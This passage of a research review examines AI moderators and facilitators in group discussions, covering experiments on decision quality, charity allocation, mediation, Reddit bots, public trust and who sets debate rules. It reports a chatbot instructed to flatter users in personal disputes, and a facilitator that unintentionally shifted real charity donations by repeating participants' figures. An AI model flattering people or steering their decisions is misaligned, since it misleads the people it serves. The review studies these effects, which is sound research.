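Córdova and colleagues reported the clearest benefit, with a facilitator that scores three possible interventions before it speaks. They gave 138 groups of three a "hidden profile" task, in which each member has part of the information and the group can find the best option only by combining the parts.

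The groups had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each person saw six ratings per candidate, including two that nobody else in the group had. Everyone knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each person's own information pointed to a different candidate. After at least five minutes of text chat, the members voted separately, and they earned a bonus if all three chose correctly.

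The researchers compared groups without a facilitator to groups with one of two versions of the AI facilitator, which posted either to the whole group or privately to each member. Fifteen of the 46 unaided groups chose correctly (32.6%), as did 26 of the 46 groups (56.5%) with each version. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The facilitator multiplied the odds of success by an estimated 2.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.28.

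Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. They also made fewer vague remarks and sent more messages about how to reach a decision. Groups with private facilitators didn't reveal significantly more private facts, but they repeated facts that everyone already had roughly half as often. Both kinds of facilitator led to about 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate.

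A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading the last dissenter in groups where two members already had the right answer.

Participants preferred the shared facilitator on seven of eight measures, and some disliked getting different messages than their teammates got. In a quarrel, a moderator that wrote to Ana and Ben separately could correct each of them privately, but neither could check what it had told the other.

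Alsobay and colleagues had earlier run a larger experiment of this kind and found no improvement in decisions. Each of 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose which of three invented cities should host a sporting event. The full set of facts favoured Eldoron, which scored 6 to Myloria's 2. But each member's information sheet favoured Myloria, because Eldoron's advantages were scattered across the five sheets. The groups were divided into four sets of about 70, which had either no facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator or GPT-4o as facilitator.

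GPT-4o got people to share more. Its groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did, and every member contributed a new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of unaided groups. It addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. But only 23% of its groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of unaided groups and 30% of groups with a human facilitator, and these differences could be due to chance.

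The extra facts barely changed which city looked best. If each group had added up the good and bad points its members mentioned, 63% of GPT-4o's groups would have chosen Eldoron, compared with 60% of the unaided groups. The groups' choices were also more closely related to what they heard about Myloria than to what they heard about Eldoron.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain their results:

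| | Choosing a city | Choosing a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the AI spoke | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When an intervention scored above 70 |
| Members' first preferences | Everyone's facts favoured the same wrong city | Each person's facts favoured a different candidate |
| Payment | Flat fee | Bonus for a unanimous correct vote |
| Correct without a facilitator | 31% | 32.6% |
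| Correct with AI | 23% | 56.5% |

Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator's design made the difference, since it chose when to intervene and argued for alternatives when a group agreed too quickly. The tasks may matter just as much. People who arrive with three different favourites have to compare their reasons, but five people who all prefer Myloria may see nothing to discuss. The hiring groups also had an exact rule for the right answer, while the city groups had to judge how much each fact mattered.

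### Dividing real money

Most arguments about values can't be checked against a correct answer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (June 2026) describes two experiments in which 879 people decided how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Groups of three completed three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, members privately proposed a split, discussed it for five minutes, then privately proposed a final split. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the real donations.

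The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second, with 225 groups, used only Gemini. It compared groups with no facilitator, groups whose facilitator mainly summarised, and groups whose facilitator followed a list of problems to watch for, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

AI facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement. There was little room for an increase, because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion. The reward for agreeing also applied to every group, with or without AI.

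The groups' decisions did change. In the second experiment, the Global Fund for Women's share of the money was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. Three charities divided each round's money, so the average share was about 33%, and a drop of 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. The donations were real, so the Global Fund for Women received less money because of the facilitator.

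This is outcome steering, though apparently unintended. The researchers noticed in the transcripts that the facilitators often repeated splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. A figure may seem like a natural starting point when an apparently neutral party repeats it. If Ben says that vans need access until noon and the moderator includes "until noon" in its summary, the group may use noon as the starting point for bargaining even though nobody has argued for it.

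The researchers hadn't designed the experiments to test for steering, and they looked at many charities, so the smaller shifts could be due to chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women is less likely to be (p < 0.001). Even so, no one knows what the right share was, and the averages alone don't show whether people were unduly influenced or thought harder.

### Structure and pressure to agree

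A facilitator can help a group organise its discussion or push the group towards agreement. In the hiring task, both could improve the result, because once someone had worked out the best candidate, the others had good reason to agree. At the street meeting, Ana and Ben could know every relevant fact and still disagree about whether safer streets matter more than easy deliveries. If Ben gives in because the moderator keeps asking for common ground, the group agrees more but hasn't necessarily made a better decision.

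Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help on questions with no correct answer. In Tessler and colleagues' study, the Habermas Machine brought people closer together on political questions, but participants wrote in private and were not prompted in a live chat.

The instructions also matter. In the first charity experiment, the facilitators' prompt made agreement the goal, whereas the hiring facilitator could intervene when people agreed too soon. An operator who wants structure without pressure could tell the moderator to list open questions and call on quiet people, but not to propose a settlement or present one person's figure as the group's.

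### Adding missing arguments

A moderator can also widen a discussion by raising arguments the group has missed. Vuk and colleagues built ArgumentBot to do this and tested it in two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five chatted for ten minutes about whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model identified which arguments on the list the group had not yet raised, and the bot picked one at random and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered".

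In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. The second experiment tested whether knowing the bot was AI made a difference. Groups averaged 17.4 arguments when the bot was named "Alex (Moderator)", 16.6 when it was named "Alex (AI Moderator)" and 15.4 without a bot. The difference between the two labels wasn't statistically significant, so disclosure didn't clearly weaken the effect.

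The bot introduced three arguments, so an increase of one or two is modest. The count covers arguments that participants mentioned, including those the bot had raised first. People may therefore have been responding to its suggestions more than thinking of new arguments.

This moderator also steers the discussion, though more openly. Whoever compiles the list decides which arguments count as missing, and an expert survey might leave out what local people care about. Even a good suggestion could do harm, because if the bot mentioned the bus stop before Cem managed to speak, the group would hear his argument without his having taken part.

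### Being heard and feeling heard

Facilitators that claim to include everyone have to be judged on whether quiet people say more and whether they feel that others listened to them. In the experiments, facilitators rarely improved both.

| Experiment | Measured participation | How people felt |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | No more equal with AI | Many praised the AI for including everyone, but average ratings didn't rise |
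| Choosing a city | Every member contributed a fact in more groups | No clear change in how much they felt they had contributed |
| Adding missing arguments | No more equal with the bot | In the second experiment, people felt they had less chance to take part |
| Choosing a candidate | Equally uneven with and without AI | No clear change in ratings of the group's discussion |

The charity researchers call their result an "illusion of inclusion". Participants in the second experiment clearly preferred having a facilitator. When they explained why, 90 people who preferred the summariser and 106 who preferred the problem-spotter mentioned inclusion. But messages were divided among participants about as unevenly as before. Groups also sent slightly fewer messages, averaging 14 per round instead of 15.

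The evidence for the illusion is weaker than the name suggests. Right after each round, people rated how heard and understood they had felt from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either type. The evidence for a feeling of inclusion therefore comes from the reasons people gave at the end for their preferences, and those who preferred no facilitator didn't mention it. Counting messages is also a crude measure. If the moderator asks Cem one good question and the group takes his answer seriously, he has gained a lot with a single message.

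Participants' preferences are a poor guide to how much a moderator lets them speak. In the first charity experiment, Gemini wrote about 539 words per five-minute round, while the three people together wrote 116. GPT-5 mini wrote even more than Gemini. Claude Haiku wrote much less, and people in its groups wrote slightly more than those in the other groups, but it was the least popular of the three moderators. Choosing a moderator by its ratings might therefore leave people less room to talk.

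Vuk and colleagues found that their bot made people feel less included without changing who spoke. In the second experiment, participants rated their chance to take part lower, whatever the bot's label. In three of the four versions, they also felt the discussion represented people's views less well. These effects were small. Perhaps a reminder of missing arguments made the discussion seem incomplete, or people disliked the interruptions.

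Only the city experiment clearly got more people to contribute. GPT-4o's job there was to make sure that everyone shared what they knew, and it kept calling on people by name. This suggests that a moderator could invite Cem directly, then check whether he spoke and whether anyone replied.

### Experiments with hostility

Hardly any participants in these experiments were angry. They were paid strangers discussing fictional cities, job candidates, charities or healthcare. The researchers in the charity study acknowledge that their task involved little conflict and that many groups nearly agreed from the start.

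*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) used a dispute that was closer to a real quarrel. Each of 164 people played an online seller, and GPT-4o played a buyer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The buyer and seller had already posted bad reviews of each other, and they argued over a refund, the reviews and apologies. GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, 50 had an untrained human mediator, and 59 had no mediator.

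The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rate the emotion in the sellers' messages from 0 to 1. Negative emotion averaged 0.24 just before GPT-5 stepped in and 0.18 just after. This fall could have happened naturally, since mediators tend to step in when tempers are high. To check, the researchers took the disputes that had no mediator and had a model mark where it would have intervened. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly at those points, or after messages from human mediators.

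The calmer messages didn't clearly lead to more settlements. Someone walked away from 47% of the disputes with GPT-5, 58% of those with a human mediator and 54% of those with no mediator. These differences could be due to chance. GPT-5 suggested trade-offs much more often than the human mediators did, such as the buyer returning the jersey for a refund and both sides updating their reviews. It could do this partly because the program had told it, like the human mediators, what each side's priorities were. At the street meeting, a mediator would first have to find out that Ben needs deliveries.

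The emotion ratings are also rough. On a sample of messages, their correlation with human ratings was moderate for anger (0.58) but close to zero for fear (0.03), which also counted as negative emotion. The sellers were playing a role against a machine, and they stood to lose a bonus of up to $3 but not the respect of people they knew.

Other work on mediation tests an AI's messages without having the AI mediate live. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, 106 people compared interventions in recorded disputes, and 71 preferred the AI's to an untrained person's. The team then ran 98 live disputes with human mediators. Mediators whose actions were closer to what GPT-4o would have done got better outcomes. Easy disputes could produce the same pattern, since a model and a sensible person would both mostly stay silent in them.

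*AI-Driven Mediation Strategies for Audience Depolarisation in Online Debates* (Govers et al., 2024) studied the audience instead. People read polarised discussions with different styles of AI mediator. An accommodating mediator was about three times as likely as no mediator to make readers' opinions less polarised, while forceful and compromising ones did poorly. Calming the audience is useful in a public debate, but the readers could only guess how the debaters would react.

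### Field trials on Reddit

Two field trials reached people who had been hostile. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited people to talk privately with a chatbot if their comments had been removed and had scored high for toxicity on Perspective API. About 12%, or 893 people, accepted. Some formed a control group that never got a chat. The others talked to GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4, without payment.

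The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Many participants became defensive or found the chatbots condescending. The researchers then made the chatbots' tone more casual and had them ask broader questions, such as what makes an online conversation productive. Hostility fell from 29% of conversations to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%.

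The new approach may not fully explain the better results. The researchers had also changed the invitation so that it no longer mentioned the removed comment, and only 9% of people accepted it, compared with 20% before, so the second group may have been easier to talk to. Still, the complaints about condescension suggest that a moderator could seem condescending if it opens by asking Ana to account for what she said.

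None of the chatbots significantly changed how toxic people's comments were over the following month. Some participants had expressed remorse or asked for advice, so a thoughtful conversation was a poor predictor of later behaviour. People with a more hostile history were also less likely to have a good conversation. The typical chat had only three messages from each side and took place after the argument. Chatting with people before they posted might have had more effect.

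*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) tested a bot that intervened directly in arguments on Reddit. Software looked for personal insults, and the bot replied publicly with one of 35 messages. People wrote the messages in advance because the trial ran from November 2019 to April 2020, before language models could do this job well. Some messages expressed appreciation, such as "We appreciate your opinions, but not your aggressive language". Others were apologies, scoldings, jokes or proposals for a compromise. The trial compared about 2,700 people who got a reply with about 21,000 who didn't.

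Over the next week, people who got a reply were just as likely to insult someone again as people who didn't. Among people who had often insulted others, those who got a reply posted fewer insults than those who didn't, but insults made up just as large a share of their comments. Hemphill and colleagues conclude that appreciative replies worked best. Their figures support this only for frequent insulters, and people who had rarely insulted anyone tended to post more insults after an appreciative reply. If Ana rarely insults anyone, a reply designed for people who often do might annoy her more than it helps.

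The team also kept the bots out of communities about sports, gaming, mental health and men's rights, because the teasing and level of hostility they saw there during a pilot made them think the bots would be unwelcome. The results therefore don't cover some of the places where telling banter from abuse is hardest.

### Students who disagree

Sway, an app for students, pairs classmates who disagree about a topic their teacher has chosen, and an AI facilitator joins each chat. According to Heterodox Academy's *Sway* (2026), the AI asks challenging questions, tries to calm tense moments and suggests better wording for unconstructive messages. The academy, which supports the app, reports in *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* that teachers at more than 80 universities use it and that students became more open and understanding.

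If students change after using Sway, the AI may not be the cause, because they also talked at length with someone who disagreed with them. A classroom is also a gentler setting than a flame war. In Bowdoin College's *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin* (2026), an economist who used Sway with a class of 22 says it went very well, although the students' eyes had widened when he explained the idea.

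*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project with Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, is now running a more direct test. It pairs people who disagree and has an AI facilitator watch their live chat for frustration, dismissive remarks, one-sided claims and repetition. The facilitator must wait for at least eight messages before speaking again. A second AI invites the quieter person to speak if that person has written less than about half as much as the other. The experiment will measure how real opponents respond to the facilitator, but because each chat has only two people, it won't measure the effect on someone in Cem's position, who is waiting for two others to stop.

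## Whether people trust an automated moderator

Experiments with live moderators can measure only the people who take part, so they miss anyone who stays away because an AI is moderating. Researchers have therefore also asked people whether they would trust an automated moderator, but they use "trust" to mean several different things.

### Four meanings of trust

Applied to Ana, the four meanings are:

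- **Willingness to join:** she would come to a meeting that an AI moderates.
- **Perceived fairness:** she believes that a warning was right and that Ben would have got the same one.
- **Compliance:** she stops labelling people, whatever she thinks of the warning.
- **Deserved trust:** the moderator really does rule accurately and evenly.

People's willingness to comply with a moderator, their belief that it is fair, and its actual fairness can each exist without the others. Ana might comply because she doesn't want to be thrown out, even though she thinks the moderator is biased. She might also trust a polite moderator that wrongly interrupts her three times as often as it does Ben, because she never sees its error rates. Surveys can measure willingness and perceived fairness, but only tests of the rulings can show whether the trust is deserved.

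### The AI penalty

The most detailed evidence on willingness to join comes from Germany. For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 adults in February 2025, using quotas to match the population by age, gender, region and education. They wrote short descriptions of twelve tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as selecting participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and flagging disruptive behaviour.

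Each person read six of the descriptions, chosen at random. In three of the six, also chosen at random, AI did the task, and in the other three humans did. After each one, people rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also rated five statements about its quality, including whether it would be fair, whether they trusted it and whether people like them would struggle to be heard.

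| Share of ratings above the midpoint | Humans do the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this drop the AI penalty. On the seven-point scales, average ratings fell by 0.30 for willingness and 0.29 for quality, which is small compared with how much the ratings varied. The drop could still matter to an organiser. If interest in a real meeting fell from 47% to 40%, the organiser would lose about one in seven of the people who might have come.

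People were especially reluctant to have AI process information and arguments, which covered summarising contributions, highlighting key arguments, mapping areas of agreement and combining opinions. They rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking. This surprised the researchers, because experts tend to see summarising as a strength of AI and fact-checking as a weakness. Perhaps people worry more about tasks that involve deciding what matters. Anyone can look up the date of the council's vote, but a summary that left out Cem's bus stop would be harder to challenge.

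The size of the penalty depended on what people thought of AI. On average, they agreed more with statements about its risks to society (4.6 out of 7) than with statements about its benefits (3.8). The table shows the penalty for people whose view of the risks or benefits was one standard deviation (about 1.3 points) from the average, calculated from the statistical model that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch published:

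| Respondent | Penalty on willingness | Penalty on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Average views | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Sees more risk | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Sees less risk | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Sees more benefit | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Sees less benefit | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The penalty was also smaller among people who thought AI could develop human qualities, such as a sense of humour or morals. General attitudes to technology made no difference. Among people who often used AI, the penalty was very slightly smaller for willingness but not for quality.

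The survey also asked people who had shown little or no interest in at least one session to explain why. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who aren't. Recruiters usually check that a group matches the population by age, gender or education, but a group could pass those checks and still have too few people who distrust AI. That would be a particular problem at a meeting about how the council should use AI.

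The survey measured interest in an imaginary session, and people often express interest in meetings they never attend. Each person also read about both AI and human moderators, which may have made the difference more noticeable than it would be in an invitation describing only one. The penalty may also differ in other countries. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), Americans reported using AI more than Germans did. But AI use made so little difference to the penalty in Germany that higher use alone wouldn't make the penalty much smaller in the United States.

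AI can also make a political conversation more appealing, at least when it replaces an opponent. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 608 people compared three minutes of talking to a supporter of the opposing party with time spent thinking about their own death. The typical participant considered the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death if the partner was human, but only 5.1 minutes if it was an AI. Someone who would rather argue with an AI than with a person might still not want an AI to judge the argument.

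### Who seems to make the ruling

Other experiments keep the ruling the same and change who appears to have made it. Marie Ozanne and colleagues did this in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (2022). According to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, nearly 400 people thought they were testing a new social media site for sharing pictures of food, but the other users were programs. Over two days, participants saw one of these users harass another in a comment, and the site attributed the moderation to other users or to an AI, or gave no source.

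When the harassment was clear, people trusted all three about equally. When the comment was ambiguous, they had more doubts about the AI's decision and about whether the system was acting in everyone's interest.

This is a problem for a debate moderator because many of the remarks it judges are ambiguous. Few people would care who stopped an outright threat, but they might care a lot who decided that Ben's bollard joke went too far. Their doubts would be reasonable, since models often misjudge jokes and sarcasm. However, the human moderators in this experiment were supposedly fellow users, so the experiment doesn't show how an AI compares with a trained chairperson. The participants were also watching someone else's quarrel, and people may react differently to a ruling against themselves.

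In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar found no overall difference in trust between AI and human moderators. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, the 676 participants used a system that sorted posts containing hate speech or suicidal thoughts. The researchers tested 18 combinations of who made the decision (AI, a human or both), whether the system flagged the post, and how much it revealed about its method. Some participants got no explanation, some got a regular one, and some could add their own words to the list the system used to classify posts.

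The average combined two opposite reactions. People who associated machines with accuracy and objectivity trusted the AI more, while those who thought machines were bad at subjective judgements trusted it less. People who added their own words to the AI's list trusted it as much as a human. Unitary's *Human vs. Machine*, a summary of the research by a company that sells moderation tools, reports that people also trusted the system more when AI and humans decided together.

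Organisers could use this by letting participants suggest changes to the rules before a meeting. But people may trust a moderator more because they had a say, even if their suggestions make its rulings worse. If Ana's supporters add "idiotic" to a list of banned words, they may trust the moderator more even though it now wrongly stops some criticism of plans.

The first experiment in *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* used messages closer to those of a debate moderator. The researchers had language models write heated exchanges, each followed by a message from a facilitator. People rated the same message lower for both warmth and competence when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. The published summary doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the difference.

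The experiment also compared ten kinds of message. People preferred those that acknowledged feelings, connected the two sides or encouraged each person to see the other's perspective. Messages about what other people do or what the community expects got the lowest ratings. So reminding everyone at the street meeting of the rule might be one of the least welcome things a moderator could do. The people who gave these ratings were reading invented quarrels rather than taking part in them.

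### Reluctance beforehand and approval afterwards

People in discussions with automated moderators are often satisfied with them. One of the longest-running examples is the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). Groups of ideally 8 to 15 people talk online while the software manages turns, tracks the agenda and privately encourages quiet people to speak. In an earlier study, the platform's developers found that participants were about as satisfied as people in comparable face-to-face discussions.

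Tessler and colleagues' 2026 review adds that people using the platform rated their discussions as highly as human-moderated ones on several points, including whether the group considered opposing arguments. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. *Beyond Moderation* tested an AI that wrote possible consensus statements between rounds of discussion and suggested what to talk about next. Participants, especially those who started with the most extreme views, preferred the conversations with AI facilitation.

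These findings seem to conflict with the AI penalty, possibly because people are wary of an AI moderator until they have tried one. In *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, people who had already seen the AI facilitator were much less averse to it than people who hadn't. In the German survey, though, experience with AI in general hardly mattered. If experience is the explanation, it probably has to be experience with an AI moderator, and using a chatbot at work wouldn't be enough. Organisers could include a short demonstration in their invitations and check whether more people sign up.

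Another explanation is that people who dislike AI don't take part, so surveys of participants leave them out. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 people, and they respond as the Germans did. About 474 would be interested in a meeting with a human moderator and 400 in one with an AI. The missing 74 would probably include many of the people most sceptical of AI, and their absence could partly explain high satisfaction among those who attended the AI's meeting.

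Random assignment solves only part of this problem. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues describe a Finnish trial in which 671 people discussed drug policy and fuel prices in groups of about ten. The researchers randomly assigned them to meet in person or on Zoom with a human moderator, or on an online platform with automated moderation. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings, and that a trial in Nepal mostly supported this.

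Because participants were randomly assigned, differences in who chose each format can't explain the Finnish result. But only 671 of the 30,000 people randomly sampled took part, or about 2%, and they may have been unusually open to any kind of organised discussion. Similar shifts in opinion also don't show that people trusted the moderators equally.

The results also depend on what people compare the AI with. In the charity experiments, participants preferred having an AI facilitator to having none, even in groups where it changed how they divided the money. The German survey compared AI with humans. The two results don't conflict, because someone could prefer a human to an AI and still prefer an AI to nobody.

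That explanation doesn't work for the Stanford platform or the Habermas Machine, because researchers compared both with humans. But those humans had limited roles or little experience. Stanford's method trains moderators to stay neutral and keep their opinions to themselves, and much of their remaining work is managing turns and time, which software can do well. The Habermas Machine was compared with ordinary participants who had some training. None of these comparisons involved a skilled mediator handling a quarrel like Ana and Ben's, where people have the most reason to doubt an AI's judgement.

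### What labels and explanations change

Being told that something is an AI seems to affect what people think of it more than what they do, so operators may have less reason to hide that a moderator is an AI, even if people doubt AI moderators. Vuk and colleagues tested ArgumentBot, which raised missing arguments, and found that the AI label didn't clearly weaken the bot's effect. Ratings of how well the discussion represented different views also fell by almost the same amount with either moderator label.

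Labelling the bot as an AI may still have reduced its authority. Without the label, the bot prompted more arguments when its name included "Moderator" than when it appeared to be an ordinary participant. With the label, the two roles had similar effects. This is weak evidence, because direct comparisons between labelled and unlabelled bots found no significant difference.

A label also doesn't protect people from a biased AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real dispute in their lives. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Participants saw either no label, a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it tended to flatter users, or that warning with a description of the harm flattery can cause.

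The labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. If a moderator kept taking Ben's side, telling him it was an AI might lower his opinion of it without making him any less sure that he was right. However, the study tested a private adviser, and in a public debate Ana could object.

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, cites earlier research on telling users why their posts were removed. That research found that explanations guided users' behaviour effectively, with no significant difference between those from human moderators and those from bots. This is evidence of compliance rather than trust, because a user could learn from an explanation which words to avoid and still think the rule was unfair.

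Explanations may also increase trust. According to Unitary, people in Molina and Sundar's experiment who got more information about the system trusted it more and felt they understood it better. But people who feel they understand a system can't necessarily tell whether its rulings are right. Since models can generate convincing explanations for wrong rulings, explanations could lead people to trust those rulings too.

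Operators have a good reason to tell people that a moderator is an AI, even where the law doesn't require it. In Ozanne and colleagues' experiment, people were more sceptical of the AI only when the comment was ambiguous, which is when a moderator is more likely to be wrong. Hiding the AI would remove a useful reason to question those rulings. If a human decides the ambiguous cases, the operator could tell participants that too.

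### Political differences

Penn State reports that conservatives in Molina and Sundar's study were more likely than others to trust AI moderation. *Factors related to user perceptions of artificial intelligence (AI)-based content moderation* (2023) also found that people's views of AI moderators were related to their political ideology, their familiarity with AI moderators, and their acceptance of algorithms.

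Conservatives may trust AI more because they suspect human moderators of bias and might see a machine as neutral. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) cites a 2020 report that 90% of US Republicans believed social media platforms censored political views.

Conservatives who welcomed an AI moderator as neutral might change their minds after reading a few of its summaries, because most of the models that Stray and colleagues tested wrote answers that liberals liked better. The evidence on trust is from 2023 or earlier, before most people had much experience with language models, so political attitudes towards AI moderators may have changed since.

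### When people trust the wrong moderator

People don't always choose the help that would benefit them most. Mohammadi and Yasseri asked 893 people to write notes adding context to social media posts, then revise them after getting feedback from GPT-4. The feedback supported the note, argued against it or just restated it. People were less likely to engage with opposing feedback, but among those who engaged with the feedback they got, the opposing kind was most likely to improve their notes. The people who engaged with opposing feedback may have been more motivated to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

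Mohammadi and Yasseri also cite an experiment in which a politically biased AI helped participants judge headlines better by presenting opposing views, although the participants considered it less trustworthy. An operator who tunes a moderator for high trust ratings could therefore end up with one that flatters people. It might praise Ana's plan to her and sympathise with Ben about deliveries without asking either of them a difficult question.

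One way an operator could test whether trust is deserved is to have people rate how much they trust individual rulings from past meetings, some of them deliberately wrong. If they trust the wrong rulings as much as the right ones, their trust doesn't show how good the moderator is. The test would need clear cases as well as ambiguous ones like Ben's joke, where nobody can say for certain which ruling is wrong.

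## Who sets the rules, and how rulings are explained and appealed

Whoever chooses the questions and writes the rules can tilt a debate before it starts, even if the moderator then rules evenly on every remark. If the organisers of the street meeting open with "How can we stop cars endangering children?", Ben starts on the defensive, whereas "Should the council cut shops off from their deliveries?" puts Ana in that position. Swapping the names on individual remarks wouldn't reveal either problem.

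### A debate run by one side

On October 21, 2025, John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, held a 40-minute "debate" on YouTube with an AI version of his Democratic opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, who had declined to debate him. Reid stood at a podium beside a screen showing her picture, and a synthetic version of her voice read the answers. According to Governing's *A Fake Debate in Virginia Raises Real Questions About AI in Politics* (2025), his campaign compiled the answers from her website, interviews and occasionally far-right news sites. The sources appeared on screen.

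The moderator was synthetic too, but reports differ on how the campaign made it. WSLS's *Republican Lt. Governor candidate John Reid hosts AI “debate”* describes an AI moderator that "governs the debate", while Semafor's *Virginia AI debate highlights new political tactics* (2025) calls it a "recorded moderator". The news outlet Governing describes a disembodied voice and a still image of a man in a jacket and tie. In Fox News' *Virginia Lt. Gov. candidate enlists AI to represent Dem opponent* (2025), a Reid representative says that AI supplied only the likenesses and voices of Hashmi and the moderator. If so, the moderator was a scripted presenter, and no language model was following the discussion or deciding when to step in.

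A scripted presenter can still tilt a debate through the choice of questions. In the debate described in the Washington Examiner's *Virginia GOP lieutenant governor candidate ‘debates’ AI version of his opponent*, the topics included school choice, immigration, transgender issues and a scandal over text messages by Jay Jones, the Democratic candidate for attorney general. A question about a scandal in one party puts that party's candidate on the defensive, even if the moderator asks it politely.

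Reid told WSLS that he could have had the AI Hashmi repeat the "most outlandish crazy thing she has ever said", but thought that would be unfair. His own restraint was the main safeguard, since Hashmi wasn't there to object to a question or put a quotation in context.

Organisers who mean to be fair have similar power. On Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, which runs video discussions without a human moderator, they prepare an agenda with arguments for and against each proposal. Some of the software's prompts to quiet participants suggest the least-discussed argument on the agenda, so they won't include an argument the organisers left out. Gelauff and colleagues note that people may not recognise preparing the agenda as moderation.

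At candidate forums run by the League of Women Voters of Minnesota, candidates agree to the rules in advance. The street meeting's organisers could do the same by showing Ana and Ben the questions, the rule on insults and the moderator's instructions, and letting each ask for changes.

### Three ways to divide the work

Once the debate starts, the organisers also have to decide how much the model may do alone. Suppose Ana has just said, "people like you never care". There are three main ways to handle it:

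| Arrangement | What happens next | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests and a human acts | The model flags the remark and drafts a warning. The chairperson reads both, then sends, edits or drops the warning. | The chairperson |
| The model acts and a human reviews | The model warns Ana at once. If she objects, a human reads the transcript and upholds or withdraws the warning. | The model, unless someone objects |
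| Participants vote | Software flags the remark and privately asks the others whether it was abusive. The result triggers a penalty or goes to a human. | The group, or a human who has seen its vote |

### When the model only suggests

In *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs*, Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024) tested a model as a moderator for Polis, a website where people submit short comments on a public issue and vote on each other's. Polis moderators mainly remove comments that are irrelevant, repeat an earlier point or combine several ideas. The researchers gave Mixtral, an open model from 2023, comments from five past discussions in Kentucky and New Zealand and compared its decisions with those of the human moderators.

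The simplest of eight set-ups, which asked Mixtral to accept, reject or say it was unsure, worked best. It wrongly rejected only 6% of acceptable comments, but its F1 score was just 0.24. In the largest discussion, from Bowling Green, Kentucky, the moderators had removed 289 of 896 comments. Judging by the published scores, Mixtral caught about one in six of those. Asking it to write out its reasoning first didn't reliably help.

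Bhatia and Sukthankar concluded that Mixtral wasn't reliable enough to replace human moderators, but could assist them because it rarely rejected good comments. Mixtral judged each comment separately, so it could not easily detect repeated points. A current model could read the whole discussion at once and would probably do better.

A low false positive rate isn't enough to make a good assistant, though. A chairperson in Bowling Green who checked only the comments that Mixtral flagged would have missed about five-sixths of those that needed removing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this risk as part of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In fields such as aviation, people have overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and have followed its bad advice.

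People who like AI may be more likely to accept its mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels for tables of emissions data. Those with favourable attitudes to AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Sceptics changed more of the correct suggestions, but they were more accurate overall. This comparison covers fewer than half of the participants, because the rest didn't answer the questions about attitudes.

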